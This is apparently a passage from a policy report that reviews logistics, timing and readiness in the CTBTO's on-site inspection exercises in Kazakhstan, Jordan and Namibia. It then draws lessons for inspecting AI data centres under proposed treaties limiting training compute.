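Parts of the column for Jordan seem to describe the plan for that exercise rather than what happened. Summers and Bramnik list "a full set of 50 stations" for passive seismic monitoring, for instance, but the inspectors in Jordan set up only 18. Entries such as "full or partial" also seem to predate the outcome. The number of techniques does match the CTBTO's earlier figures of ten in Kazakhstan and 15 in Jordan, if the argon demonstration counts as one of the ten.

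The clearest progress is in xenon measurement. The inspectors in Kazakhstan did not attempt it, and those in Jordan relied on support from signatory states. By 2025 the CTBTO rated it as fully available and had tested the complete field laboratory. Multispectral imaging progressed in the same way. The CTBTO is therefore less dependent on borrowed instruments, which might not be available when an inspection is requested.

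Progress on argon-37, the more useful gas for most of an inspection, has been much slower. Seventeen years after the Kazakhstan exercise, the CTBTO still had no field system of its own. It signed a contract for a prototype in late 2024 and reported that the project was still in the design phase at the end of 2025. The plan for Namibia was therefore to send samples to laboratories elsewhere.

The main drawback of sending samples abroad is that the results may come too late to guide the search. If an argon result comes back after two weeks, the crews may have left the site, or the inspection may be nearly over. Radioactive decay is a smaller problem, because a sample loses only about 13 percent of its argon-37 during a week in transit, compared with about 60 percent for xenon-133. Samples sent abroad also fall under the Protocol's extra rules on outside laboratories.

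Drilling remains the largest gap. Neither earlier exercise included it, and the CTBTO had only a concept for it for 2026. The background document from August 2025 lists drilling, argon-37 and active seismic surveys as capability gaps. A month later, Summers and Bramnik rated active surveys as fully available, apparently because the CTBTO could hire a contractor to provide the source of the waves. So "available" in the table can mean that the CTBTO owns the equipment or that it has arranged to rent it.

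### Tests and training before the exercise

Some techniques improved after Summers and Bramnik drew up their table. Late in 2025, 13 experts from seven signatory states joined Slovak specialists and CTBTO staff in the Čachtická cave area in western Slovakia to test active seismic surveys, resonance seismometry and electrical measurements. The caves are useful targets because they are real cavities, which the organizers in Jordan could not provide. With technical support from China, the group also tested distributed acoustic sensing, which uses a fibre-optic cable as a long line of vibration sensors. The CTBTO reported the test but did not say how well the methods found the caves.

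Several other changes address faults from the earlier exercises. The equipment for the first overflight, some of which failed in Jordan, now lets up to four inspectors record sound and video at the same time and links each observation to a position. The CTBTO bought two new generator sets, which may help prevent power cuts like those in Kazakhstan. New software brings xenon and particle results together for review, a step towards the data fusion that Burnett and colleagues recommended.

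The seismic stations can now transmit their recordings, so crews don't have to drive out to collect them. A full set of 50 stations spread evenly over 900 square kilometres would be about 4.2 kilometres apart, within the range that CTBTO staff preferred after Kazakhstan. The number of stations the inspectors used is not publicly known.

Canada agreed to supply two gamma imagers that can detect radiation from all directions. They could be especially helpful in Erongo, where inspectors might need to tell whether a high reading comes from one object or from the surrounding ground. Tests of a prototype were promising, according to the CTBTO.

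Skills can also fade during a twelve-year gap. The designated team leaders and their deputies trained in decision-making in London in July 2025, and 23 people practised a full cycle of planning missions and reporting results in November. At the end of the year, every surrogate inspector had to pass two timed tests to stay on the roster. Summers and Bramnik also planned training for Namibian experts and field tests of flights and communications in Namibia.

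A group of CTBTO research fellows compared the Kazakhstan and Jordan exercises and recommended better logistics and data integration for the Namibia exercise, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

### What is known about the exercise itself

Few details of the fieldwork are public. Hartman reported on 16 October that teams had begun searching for the planted sites. On 16 November, four days before the scheduled end, Floyd told Kommersant that the exercise was very realistic and that this was valuable because planners could not foresee everything on paper. He did not say what the inspectors had found.

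As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public closing statement or evaluation, so it is unknown which of the 17 techniques the inspectors used, how well the equipment worked, or whether they found the evidence the organizers had placed. Readers cannot infer this from the table's last column, because an available instrument may have gone unused or broken down.

A detailed assessment will probably take months. The CTBTO prepared for it by revising its evaluation methods after the 2024 exercise in Hungary, and its work programme for 2026 and 2027 includes a review of the Namibia exercise. After the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan, the main expert meetings took place the following spring. A similar schedule would put the meetings on Namibia in the first half of 2027. The work programme also calls for a multi-year plan to make inspections ready for the treaty's entry into force.

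## Whether a real inspection could start on time

Under the treaty, an inspection team has six days from the request to reach the inspected state. The organizers did not time this journey in any of the three large exercises, because they had arranged the travel and sent the freight in advance. A real team could meet the deadline only if enough trained people could leave at once, their equipment was ready to fly, and the inspected state let both in. To find anything, the team would also need a working base within days of arrival.

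### The launch rehearsal at Guntramsdorf

In April 2012, the CTBTO used its equipment store in Guntramsdorf, south of Vienna, to rehearse launching an inspection. This was part of the first build-up exercise for the full-scale exercise in Jordan. Timing began when the fictional state of Equilibria requested an inspection, according to CTBTO's *How does it all start?* Tibor Tóth, then executive secretary, played the Director-General and signed the inspection mandate.

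Staff made many of the decisions that a real launch would require, on a timetable that was compressed only to a limited extent. The logistics team worked through its tasks for the first 120 hours. A "core team" from the secretariat wrote the first inspection plan because inspectors from abroad could not reach Vienna within a few hours. In a real case, some of these planners would also go into the field, which would save time on briefing the others.

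According to Sweeney, Gordon MacLeod told the review meeting that autumn that the planners had generally kept up with their deadlines. His assessment doesn't include times for individual tasks, and it mostly concerns office work. The plan for the exercise was to load equipment for departure without shipping it, and to check the team's tickets without sending the whole team anywhere.

The rehearsal also exposed several faults. The equipment database was not fully working, so staff had great difficulty preparing the list that the inspected state would check. Poor computer links slowed the exchange of information. Several groups shared responsibility for logistics, and participants feared that an urgent task could go undone because everyone assumed someone else was doing it. Staff had corrected the equipment list by the next exercise in September. The rehearsal was therefore useful, although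 it could not show that a team would arrive on time.

### Calling up 40 people

During the simulation, the CTBTO contacted 120 potential inspectors, and a third of them said they were available. Those 40 people would be just enough for the largest team the treaty normally allows. The team can be smaller, and secretariat staff can fill some of the places. But the 40 might include too few specialists in one technique, or citizens of the requesting state, who are not allowed to serve.

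By the end of 2025 the roster had grown to 140 people. If each had a one-in-three chance of being free, independently of the others, about 47 would be available on average, and the chance of getting fewer than 40 would be about 10 percent. With a roster of 120, that chance would be nearly 50 percent. Rare skills are a bigger problem. If only six people on the roster could run the xenon laboratory, for example, there would be a 35 percent chance that fewer than two were free. A holiday season or an epidemic would make all these figures worse, because many people would be unavailable at the same time.

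Even inspectors who are available may not be able to leave at once. At least two travelled to the 2012 rehearsal, from Mexico and China, and one of the staff involved said the short notice made travel hard to arrange. The personnel team wanted inspectors' contracts in place beforehand, visa details in the roster database, and open return tickets. In Kazakhstan, according to Sweeney, the organizers had arranged travel, medical checks and vaccinations in advance, outside the treaty's deadlines. A missing vaccination alone could rule out an otherwise suitable inspector, because a yellow fever certificate becomes valid only ten days after a first injection.

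The timed tests for staying on the roster cover what people know, not how many could be at an airport the next day.

### Packing and flying the equipment

The amount of equipment has grown since 2008:

| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | About 50 tonnes | 120 tons at the last rehearsal, in 2013 | About 150 tonnes |
| Transport | By air to Almaty | In containers | By sea and air |
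| Timing of freight | 16 days before the team reached its camp | In advance | In advance |
| Fictional approval to fieldwork | 8 days | 8 days | Not public |
| Base | Tented camp | Car park, with a hotel nearby | Coastal town |
| Cost | About $6 million | $10.3 million to about $20 million | N$150 million |

The costs are only roughly comparable, because the higher figure for Jordan includes outside contributions and Hartman does not explain what the N$150 million for Namibia covers. New Era's *Namibia to support global nuclear test verification efforts* (2025) equates N$100 million with five million euros, so the Namibia figure would be about 7.5 million euros. A real launch might also cost more for the same work, because the organization would have to charter aircraft at a few days' notice.

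Almost eleven months before the exercise, the CTBTO announced the weight of the freight for Namibia and its plan to send it by sea and air. A real team could not send its first load by sea, because a ship travelling at 15 knots would take about 15 days to cover the roughly 10,000 kilometres from a North Sea port to Walvis Bay, not counting loading and customs. A large cargo aircraft carries roughly 100 tonnes, so 150 tonnes would need at least two flights.

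But the team would not need all of this on the first day. Radar, gravity meters and other equipment for the continuation period could follow about three weeks later. A first load of 50 tonnes, as in Kazakhstan, would fit into one large aircraft. The inspectors there did not measure xenon, so a team that wanted a full radionuclide laboratory from the start would have to bring more than 50 tonnes.

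Before the Jordan exercise, the CTBTO introduced the Intermodal Rapid Deployment System, a set of containers that can travel by different kinds of transport and that crews can work from directly, using the equipment inside. To save time when a request arrives, staff clean, test and calibrate the instruments in advance, during quiet periods, so that certifying them for an inspection requires little more than a signature. Load plans show what goes into each container and how to arrange the containers at the base.

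This worked less smoothly at the September 2012 exercise in Austria. Participants asked for large labels on the container doors, a searchable list of the contents, and photographs to help them repack. One official also said it had been important to maintain and seal the equipment three to four weeks before the exercise. A real inspection request would not come with three weeks' warning, so the equipment has to be ready all the time.

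The CTBTO has since improved this part of the launch. It says it received five new "flight pods" in 2025, two for the lower deck of a cargo aircraft and three for the main deck. Its equipment database now records dangerous goods and connects to software for planning container loads. This should help because airlines have special rules for items such as lithium batteries and compressed gas, and one undeclared box can hold up a shipment.

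The organization would still need an aircraft. After the 2012 rehearsal, the logistics team called standing agreements with shipping companies vital. Summers and Bramnik reported in September 2025, 13 months before the exercise in Namibia, that the CTBTO was making progress on contracts for shipping, aircraft rental and accommodation. That lead time suits an exercise, but a real inspection would depend on contracts that already oblige a carrier to provide an aircraft within days.

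### Entering the inspected state

The inspected state may also have as little as six days to find escorts, arrange transport and decide which sites to protect. When a request arrives, the CTBTO therefore wants to immediately send the state a detailed list of the help the inspectors would need, before the Executive Council has voted. The state could ignore the list. Participants at the 2012 review thought this would be self-defeating if the Council then approved the inspection, but a state that had carried out a test might prefer a late and disorganized start.

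Equipment checks could easily use up the time allowed. If the freight contained 2,000 items and each took two minutes to check, one group would need 67 hours, nearly twice the 36 hours the state has to get the team to the inspection area. Two groups working in parallel would just finish in time. At the 2012 review, participants suggested keeping the official list simple and putting the details in the packing documents. They also suggested letting a representative of the inspected state watch the packing in Austria. Both ideas could save hours, but the second needs the state's cooperation before the team leaves.

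Customs may cause further delay. The CTBTO handled 381 shipments for its monitoring network and other work in 2025, and it was still pressing states for faster, duty-free clearance. Most of that equipment goes to countries that have agreed to host a station, so a state accused of a nuclear test might take longer to clear an inspection team's equipment.

Government clearance may not be enough either. *CTBTO Integrated Field Exercise*, a research fellows' comparison of the first two large exercises (in a collection published by CTBTO, 2026), reports that inspectors in Jordan needed permission from landowners and local people to install equipment, which caused delays. In Namibia, a government committee visited Walvis Bay, Swakopmund and Arandis before the exercise to explain it to residents, according to Namib Times. A government with six days' notice would have little time for such visits,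 even if it wanted to help.

### Setting up a base

The exercises don't reliably show how long it takes to set up a base. In Kazakhstan, crews started work on the afternoon after they reached the camp, but an advance party had gone ahead to prepare it. In Jordan, the inspectors slept in a hotel and needed only a place to work. The 2012 rehearsal in Austria took seven working days, but these covered much more than building the camp, and the Austrian military gave strong support. The official who reviewed the building of that camp warned that conditions specific to the exercise had affected the timing.

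The fictional calendars also allowed more time than a real inspection might. In both Kazakhstan and Jordan, fieldwork began eight days after the imaginary Council's approval. If a real Council took its full four days to decide, the treaty would require fieldwork to start within five days of approval. Neither exercise tested this tightest timetable. The organizers chose the dates, so they are little evidence of how fast the CTBTO could have been.

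A slow set-up would shorten the initial period, because the progress report is due on day 29 whatever happens at the camp. Suppose that the team arrives on day 6, needs 36 hours to reach the inspection area, and cannot start fieldwork until the base is finished. The set-up times in this table are assumptions:

| Assumed set-up time | Fieldwork starts | Days lost out of 20 | Days left before the report | Xenon-133 left at the start |
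|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 10.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 | 25% |
| 7 days | Day 14.5 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 14% |
| 10 days | Day 17.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 10% |

The 20 days are the time remaining if fieldwork starts on day 9, the latest date the treaty allows. On day 9, 30 percent of the xenon would be left. The last column assumes the request came on the day of the explosion.

The team could not wait until the camp was finished, because fieldwork must start within 72 hours of arrival. Some members could take photographs, set up seismometers and use hand-held radiation detectors while others built the camp. If the team managed half its normal work during this time, it would lose the equivalent of less than three days to a seven-day set-up. But the laboratory could not analyse samples until it had power and shelter, and this delay would do the most harm to the shortest-lived evidence.

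An advance party could save some of this time. The 2012 rehearsal used one with specialists in operations, radionuclides and visual observation, and a participant recommended adding someone experienced in logistics. The review also proposed that the people who inspect possible campsites be able to negotiate changes on the spot. In a real inspection, though, the state would have to agree to an advance party.

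Bad weather can delay an inspection as much as a slow set-up can. In Kazakhstan, rain and wind grounded the helicopter on two days, equal to a tenth of a 20-day initial period. At Swakopmund the danger is fog, which the CTBTO fellows say can reach far inland from the cold Atlantic coast. The team would also depend on others for its helicopter. For the Namibia exercise, the CTBTO planned to rent aircraft and test its flight equipment in the country beforehand. In a real inspection, the inspected state may insist on providing the aircraft itself. An aircraft that arrived late or could not carry the team's sensors would delay the search without the state openly refusing anything.

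Crews cannot safely go far from the base until communications work. The team would carry portable satellite equipment to the point of entry, then set up a broadband link to Vienna and a radio network across the inspection area, with satellite telephones as backup. In 2012 participants tested an inflatable satellite dish in extreme weather. For the Namibia exercise, the CTBTO scheduled a separate field test of communications in early 2026, more than six months beforehand. A real team would find out only after it arrived which valleys its radios could not reach.

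Medical cover needs similar preparation. The 2012 team in Austria had no health and safety officer, and the review recommended that future teams include trained paramedics, each of whom would take one of the 40 places. In Namibia, Summers and Bramnik planned assessment visits and standby ambulances with the local authorities and the medical service of the UN offices in Vienna. Arranging this in a few days, in a country that had not invited the inspectors, would be much harder.

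### What a successful rehearsal can show

The fellows consider the first two exercises compelling evidence that inspections are reliable. They also write that the new containers resolved the logistical problems from the Kazakhstan exercise in time for the one in Jordan. This seems too strong. The containers probably helped, but the Jordanian base was next to a hotel, the freight had a head start, and the fellows themselves report that inspectors there underestimated travel times.

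The reported preparation times, seven weeks for the exercise in Kazakhstan and 28 weeks for the one in Jordan, probably cover only the final stage, since the CTBTO worked on each exercise for years. But even seven weeks is more than eight times as long as the treaty allows between a request and the team's arrival.

De Silva argues that exercises are unavoidably somewhat artificial. The organizers can choose the location, make early the arrangements that a real team would have to make under strict deadlines, and tolerate more inspectors than the Protocol permits. Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia volunteered to host, whereas an accused state might have spent days trying to persuade the Council to reject the inspection request. The people who planted the evidence wanted a search, so they had reason to choose sites that inspectors could reach.

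Most of these conditions make an exercise easier than an inspection, so a failure is more informative than a success. Suppose that an organization able to launch in six days would pass such an exercise 95 percent of the time, and one that needed two weeks would pass 90 percent of the time. If an observer at first thought the two equally likely, a pass would raise the estimated chance that the organization was fast enough from 50 to only 51 percent, while a failure would lower it to 33 percent. The real gap between the two pass rates could well be smaller, because a slow launch hardly matters when the freight has already arrived.

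The CTBTO replies that exercises reveal faults that planning on paper would miss. Oleg Rozhkov of its inspection division told New Era that the Namibia exercise was essential for reviewing current capabilities and would highlight areas for improvement. The record supports him, since exercises have shown that local diesel can stop the generators and that rodents eat the seismic cables, problems that a planning document would probably not have revealed. This is a good reason to hold exercises, but it does not show that an inspection could start on time.

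A real inspection would have some advantages over an exercise. According to the 2012 review, it would be the top priority of the whole organization, and possibly its only task, whereas much of the secretariat has to carry on with its normal work during an exercise. Exercises also require support for the control team, the evaluators and the people who play the inspected state. Governments might lend military transport aircraft in a crisis. It therefore seems plausible that a small team with portable equipment could reach many countries within six days. The exercises provide little evidence on whether a full team could be in place with a working laboratory by day 9.

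Participants at the 2012 review suggested rehearsing the movement of people, visas and freight in smaller, separate exercises, because a large exercise cannot test them in real time. For instance, the executive secretary could choose a date without warning, call the whole roster, load one aircraft and fly it to a state that had agreed to receive it at some point that year. Such a test would be fairly simple, since it would need no scenario or planted evidence, and it would mainly measure how many hours the deployment took.

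The fellows also want smaller exercises at regular intervals, to avoid another long gap. Their more ambitious proposal is a double exercise at the Russian and American test sites, Novaya Zemlya and Nevada. This would be a harder test of access because both hosts would have real secrets to protect, but it would again depend on long preparation and the hosts' consent.

### The shortage of money

More tests would cost money, and states have been slower to pay their dues. According to its June 2026 annual report, the CTBTO had collected 84.3 percent of 2025's dollar contributions and 83.5 percent of its euro contributions by the end of that year, down from 95.4 and 93.4 percent a year earlier. Only 104 of the 187 states that had then signed the treaty had paid in full. If the contributions due equaled the budget, about $12.8 million and 9.5 million euros were missing. The dollar shortfall alone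 exceeds the lower estimate of the Jordan exercise's total cost.

The signatory states also froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's nominal level, so it will buy less as prices rise. They let the organization keep $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, but $9.9 million of that was for maintaining the monitoring network. The CTBTO fellows cite a press report that Sri Lanka withdrew as host because its new government wanted to concentrate on domestic problems, including the economy.

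The Namibia exercise went ahead despite the shortfall. But being ready for a six-day launch requires yearly spending on carrier contracts, equipment maintenance and an up-to-date roster. Until the treaty enters into force, no state can request an inspection, so the CTBTO could cut this spending without any immediate effect on its work.

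## What carries over to inspections of AI facilities

No international agreement yet limits how much computing power companies may use to train AI, so no inspector has a treaty right to enter a data centre to check. For several years, researchers have studied how such checks might work, often using nuclear inspections as a model. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker saw plausible similarities. In both fields, states would have to restrict companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, deal with well-resourced opponents, and keep track of equipment that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Baker also thought that states would accept only less burdensome verification for AI, because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, though this might change.

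According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi led to plans for government talks on AI safety, which disputes over access and verification could easily disrupt.

The test ban exercises offer such talks some practical lessons about delay, readiness, secrecy and rehearsal. None carries over completely, mainly because a data centre has an address and an owner, and its computers can change tasks within seconds.

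### What inspectors would look for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with challenge inspections. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training adjusts the numbers inside an AI model, called its weights, and an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

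An inspection of a suspected site would therefore look for undeclared chips or for training beyond the limit. To check the chips, inspectors could count them and compare their serial numbers with a register that each state would update at least every 90 days. Checking for illegal training is harder because the draft allows the same chips to run finished models for ordinary users, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for.

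Inspectors of AI facilities would rarely need to search 1,000 square kilometres. Large data centres are visible in satellite images, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee. The images also showed that company announcements did not always match the activity on the ground. But an image of a roof does not show how many chips are in the building or what they are computing.

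A small site could also exceed the draft's limit, since three servers with eight H100s each would be enough and would fit in an ordinary room. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from the misuse of known ones. States would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to learn where to send inspectors to look for hidden sites.

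### Nine days at a large data centre

The test ban treaty allows up to nine days between a request for an inspection and the start of fieldwork. Evidence of an explosion can fade during that time, but the explosion itself is over. Illegal AI training could still be running when the request arrives, so the same delay could allow it to continue.

Suppose that a data centre performs 4×10^19 useful operations a second. This is roughly what 100,000 H100s would achieve at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Nine days have 777,600 seconds, so the total is

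4×10^19 × 777,600 ≈ 3×10^25 operations.

That is about 31 times the draft's limit for a single training run. It is also ten times the 3×10^24 operations that, according to Scher and colleagues, went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. The data centre would reach the limit in about seven hours.

The result depends heavily on the size of the site. The table uses the same assumed speed per chip:

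| H100s | Operations in 24 hours | Operations in nine days | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5×10^20 | 5×10^21 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5×10^22 | 3.1×10^23 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3.5×10^23 | 3.1×10^24 | 2.9 days |
| 100,000 | 3.5×10^24 | 3.1×10^25 | 7 hours |

A site with fewer than about 3,200 H100s could not start and finish a prohibited run within the nine days. The test ban timetable might therefore be fast enough to interrupt a violation at a 1,000-chip cluster if someone noticed it early, but it would be much too slow for the largest sites.

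These figures are upper limits because they assume that the whole data centre works on one prohibited run without a pause, which takes a lot of preparation and may not be efficient on so many chips. The operator would also probably hear of the request within hours, as an accused state would under the test ban treaty. A nervous operator might stop the run at once. The delay would then allow little extra training but plenty of time to get rid of evidence.

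The draft by Scher and colleagues has a much shorter deadline, requiring a state to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, others could watch the site, and officials from a member state could inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Under this rule, only a site with more than about 29,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run between the decision and the deadline.

But the 24 hours start with the decision, and the article on challenge inspections sets no deadline for reaching one. The decision would need the consent of every member of a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. No state can do this alone under the test ban treaty. A state that first asked for an explanation might also wait five days for the answer. In those five days and the one allowed for access,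 the example site could already perform 2×10^25 operations.

### What would remain on the ninth day

Xenon-133 decays at a fixed rate, so arriving on day 6 instead of day 9 would raise the share left from 30 to 45 percent, whether or not the inspected state is honest. How long computer records last depends on the operator. An honest operator could keep them for years, but a dishonest one might delete them on the first day, and arriving three days earlier might then make no difference. Delay is therefore more dangerous for some of the evidence in a data centre than it is for xenon, and almost harmless for the rest.

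The hardware is hard to remove without being noticed. If each server holds eight chips, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. Emptying the building in nine days would mean removing about 58 servers an hour, day and night, which anyone watching the gates would notice. Watching the gates would not stop data from leaving, because files can be sent out through a cable.

Several kinds of evidence could remain:

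| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and serial numbers | Whether the hardware matches the register | Does not show what the chips computed |
| Cables and network switches | Whether the chips could have trained a large model together | A site may have this ability and never use it |
| Electricity and cooling records | When the site was busy | Serving ordinary users also takes a lot of power |
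| Logs of computing jobs | Who used the chips, for how long and for what | The operator keeps them |
| Saved models and training data | What a training run produced | They are valuable secrets and may be stored elsewhere |
| Staff | What the work was for | They may lie or be afraid to talk |

The network deserves attention because, as Scher and colleagues point out, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Electricity records are useful because the power company may have its own copy. An operator who deleted the internal logs for one week would still have to explain that week's electricity use.

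Logs would be much more useful if companies had to keep them in a standard form before anyone became suspicious. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database in which each company accounts for all its computing in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Each entry would also give details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the data. Inspectors could then check whether the entries added up to the hardware's capacity.

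The check would have to be very precise. In nine days, 100,000 chips can provide 21.6 million GPU-hours. At the assumed speed, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations needs only about 690,000 of them, or 3 percent. Dean and Larsen believe that robust auditing could keep the error to around 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be good enough for their purpose, which is to verify a general slowdown in AI development. At the example site, however, 6 percent of nine days' work would be nearly twice the limit for one run. Inspectors could use logs of that quality, but they would need other evidence to clear the operator.

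Delay also matters in inspections of AI facilities, but more in some cases than in others. A fast team helps most when a run is still in progress or when someone might move the hardware. For past training, speed matters less than whether reliable records existed outside the operator's control before the inspection was requested.

### Fewer crates, but scarcer people

In the 2012 launch rehearsal, only a third of the potential inspectors were available. The Namibia exercise needed about 150 tonnes of freight, but an AI inspection should need far less equipment. A data centre has roads, electricity and shelter, and usually a hotel nearby, so the team would not need a camp, a helicopter or a field laboratory. According to MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors with access to data centres could immediately start counting chips and installing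 security cameras.

Counting every server could still take more than eight days, if two people need two minutes to check each one and five pairs work ten hours a day to cover 12,500 servers. The team could check a random sample instead. If 5 percent of the servers were unregistered, a sample of 59 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But 5 percent of the servers at this site hold about 5,000 chips, which could complete a prohibited run in six days. To find a much smaller number of unregistered chips, the team would have to check a large part of the building.

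Finding suitable inspectors may be a bigger problem than the equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think a much smaller group is critical to the most advanced work. Someone who can read a company's training code and notice what is wrong with it may well have worked for that company or a competitor, and the inspected state would have good reason to object to such a person.

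Under the draft, the inspected state and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors, so they would need to agree on a list well before any inspection. Suppose a team needs ten specialists and, as in 2012, a third of those on the list are free. The list would need about 45 names to give at least a 95 percent chance of finding ten. With only a day's notice, fewer than a third might be free, and some might be on a different continent from the site. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared group of chips within 12 hours from an international airport. A flight from Washington to Beijing takes about 14 hours, so a team that set off from home could miss the first day of access.

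The draft partly avoids this problem by placing inspectors at declared sites permanently. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present to approve training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues compare this to US nuclear power plants, which each have two resident government inspectors. The call-up problems seen in the test ban exercises would largely disappear at declared sites but remain at undeclared ones, where no inspectors would be stationed.

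Trusted instruments also need preparation. When the inspected state found broken seals on containers in Kazakhstan, it could open them and look inside. A device that monitors AI chips is harder to check by eye. The inspected state may fear that it steals data, while the other side may fear that somebody has altered it to hide a violation. For some methods, Baker and colleagues want small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure and use for the analysis. Building and vetting these would take far longer than any inspection deadline allows. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they had special hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked.

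### When the evidence is itself the secret

Negotiations over access took up a lot of time in the exercises, and in Kazakhstan a dispute over a closed site nearly ended the inspection. The test ban treaty protects secrets unrelated to the inspection, such as the layout of a military base. Inspectors can often avoid seeing these secrets because they are looking for gas, tremors or disturbed ground.

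In a data centre, the training code, data and finished model could show whether a company broke the rules, but they are also among its most valuable property, so inspectors may need to see the same things the company needs to keep secret. Hiding them from inspectors would protect the company but defeat the inspection. This is a strong reason to settle the terms of access beforehand, even more so for AI than for nuclear testing.

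Private ownership adds another party to the negotiations. A government can sign a treaty, but it then needs domestic laws that oblige companies to admit inspectors. Like the fictional owner of the isotope plant in the American-Russian exercise of 1998, data centre owners are cautious about visitors. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked for tours, some companies refused and others required a non-disclosure agreement. An inspector with legal powers could expect a different answer than the reporter got, but the owners would probably still be reluctant.

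Industry may also resist such inspections before any treaty exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper therefore recommends limiting data centre inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect such secrets. Inspecting only the largest clusters would affect fewer companies, but other methods would have to cover smaller hidden sites.

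Military sites would be even harder to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes the option of keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because visitors to a shared site might learn unrelated secrets. This would be much easier to arrange when a data centre is being planned than after inspectors arrive.

The draft treaty leaves much of this open. Its article on challenge inspections requires inspectors to take "absolute care" of sensitive information and to report only what is relevant. A separate article on approved training runs forbids them to remove data or storage devices from the training facility. The draft has no rules as detailed as the test ban treaty's on the size of closed areas or on entering buildings. Without such rules, a state could grant access within 24 hours and then spend a week negotiating over which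 rooms inspectors may enter.

AI inspections may be able to protect confidential information in a way that nuclear inspections mostly cannot. The two sides could let a trusted computer examine the code and the model on site and report only whether the company had kept to an agreed rule, rather than giving a person access to them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system in which confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could produce reliable evidence without unrestricted access to a model's weights, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

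If such systems work, inspectors will have less to negotiate during an inspection, but the two sides will still have to agree beforehand on the rule, the computer and the exact wording of its output. If the computer reported only "compliant" or "not compliant", inspectors who suspected an error would have little information to check it with. Radiation detectors that report only whether a substance is present have the same drawback.

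### Whether monitoring could replace visits

The test ban's monitoring stations are often too far from an event to determine what it was. Monitoring equipment in a data centre could be within a few centimetres of the chips, so it might detect illegal training as it happened. If it did, the delay between requesting an inspection and getting access would matter much less.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this idea by measuring the electric current that an AI chip draws. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings of the chip idling, training a model or running a finished one. A statistical model learned the pattern of current during permitted work and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. It detected all 188 episodes in which someone had mixed prohibited training with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

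The same experiment also gives a reason to keep sending inspectors. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, they would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A real system would have to combine readings from many chips, which should help because large training runs use many chips at once. Even then, inspectors might need to investigate the remaining alarms on site.

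Kimpson also found that the monitor can fail without warning if the original recording of permitted work is not trustworthy, so an inspector would probably want to be present when it is made. The working paper on low-trust verification similarly requires guards, access controls and physical inspection to make sure workers have installed and wired the devices correctly. Monitoring would thus replace some urgent visits with planned ones, which are easier to staff and less likely to cause a political crisis.

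*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing between purposes such as AI research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. These audits would resemble the routine visits of the International Atomic Energy Agency more than a test ban inspection. Some outside checks may start soon, since the White House announced that AI companies would hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Hired auditors cannot show how a company would treat uninvited inspectors, but their contracts may settle some practical questions about confidentiality.

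Monitors and audits cannot cover an undeclared data centre. Better monitoring of known sites might make hidden ones more attractive to a state that wanted to cheat. Challenge inspections would then be less frequent but more important, and would happen where inspectors had the least information.

Monitoring technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance, each of which might eventually work on its own. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. States could start using the first three fairly soon, but a state could probably evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

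*Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blog post by David (in Somerville), concludes from this that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and checking them with inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would later allow the data centres to restart. The blogger says they are not an expert, but the reasoning is sound, because it is much easier to check that a building uses almost no electricity than to check which computations it is running. An early agreement might therefore depend more on visits than a later one would.

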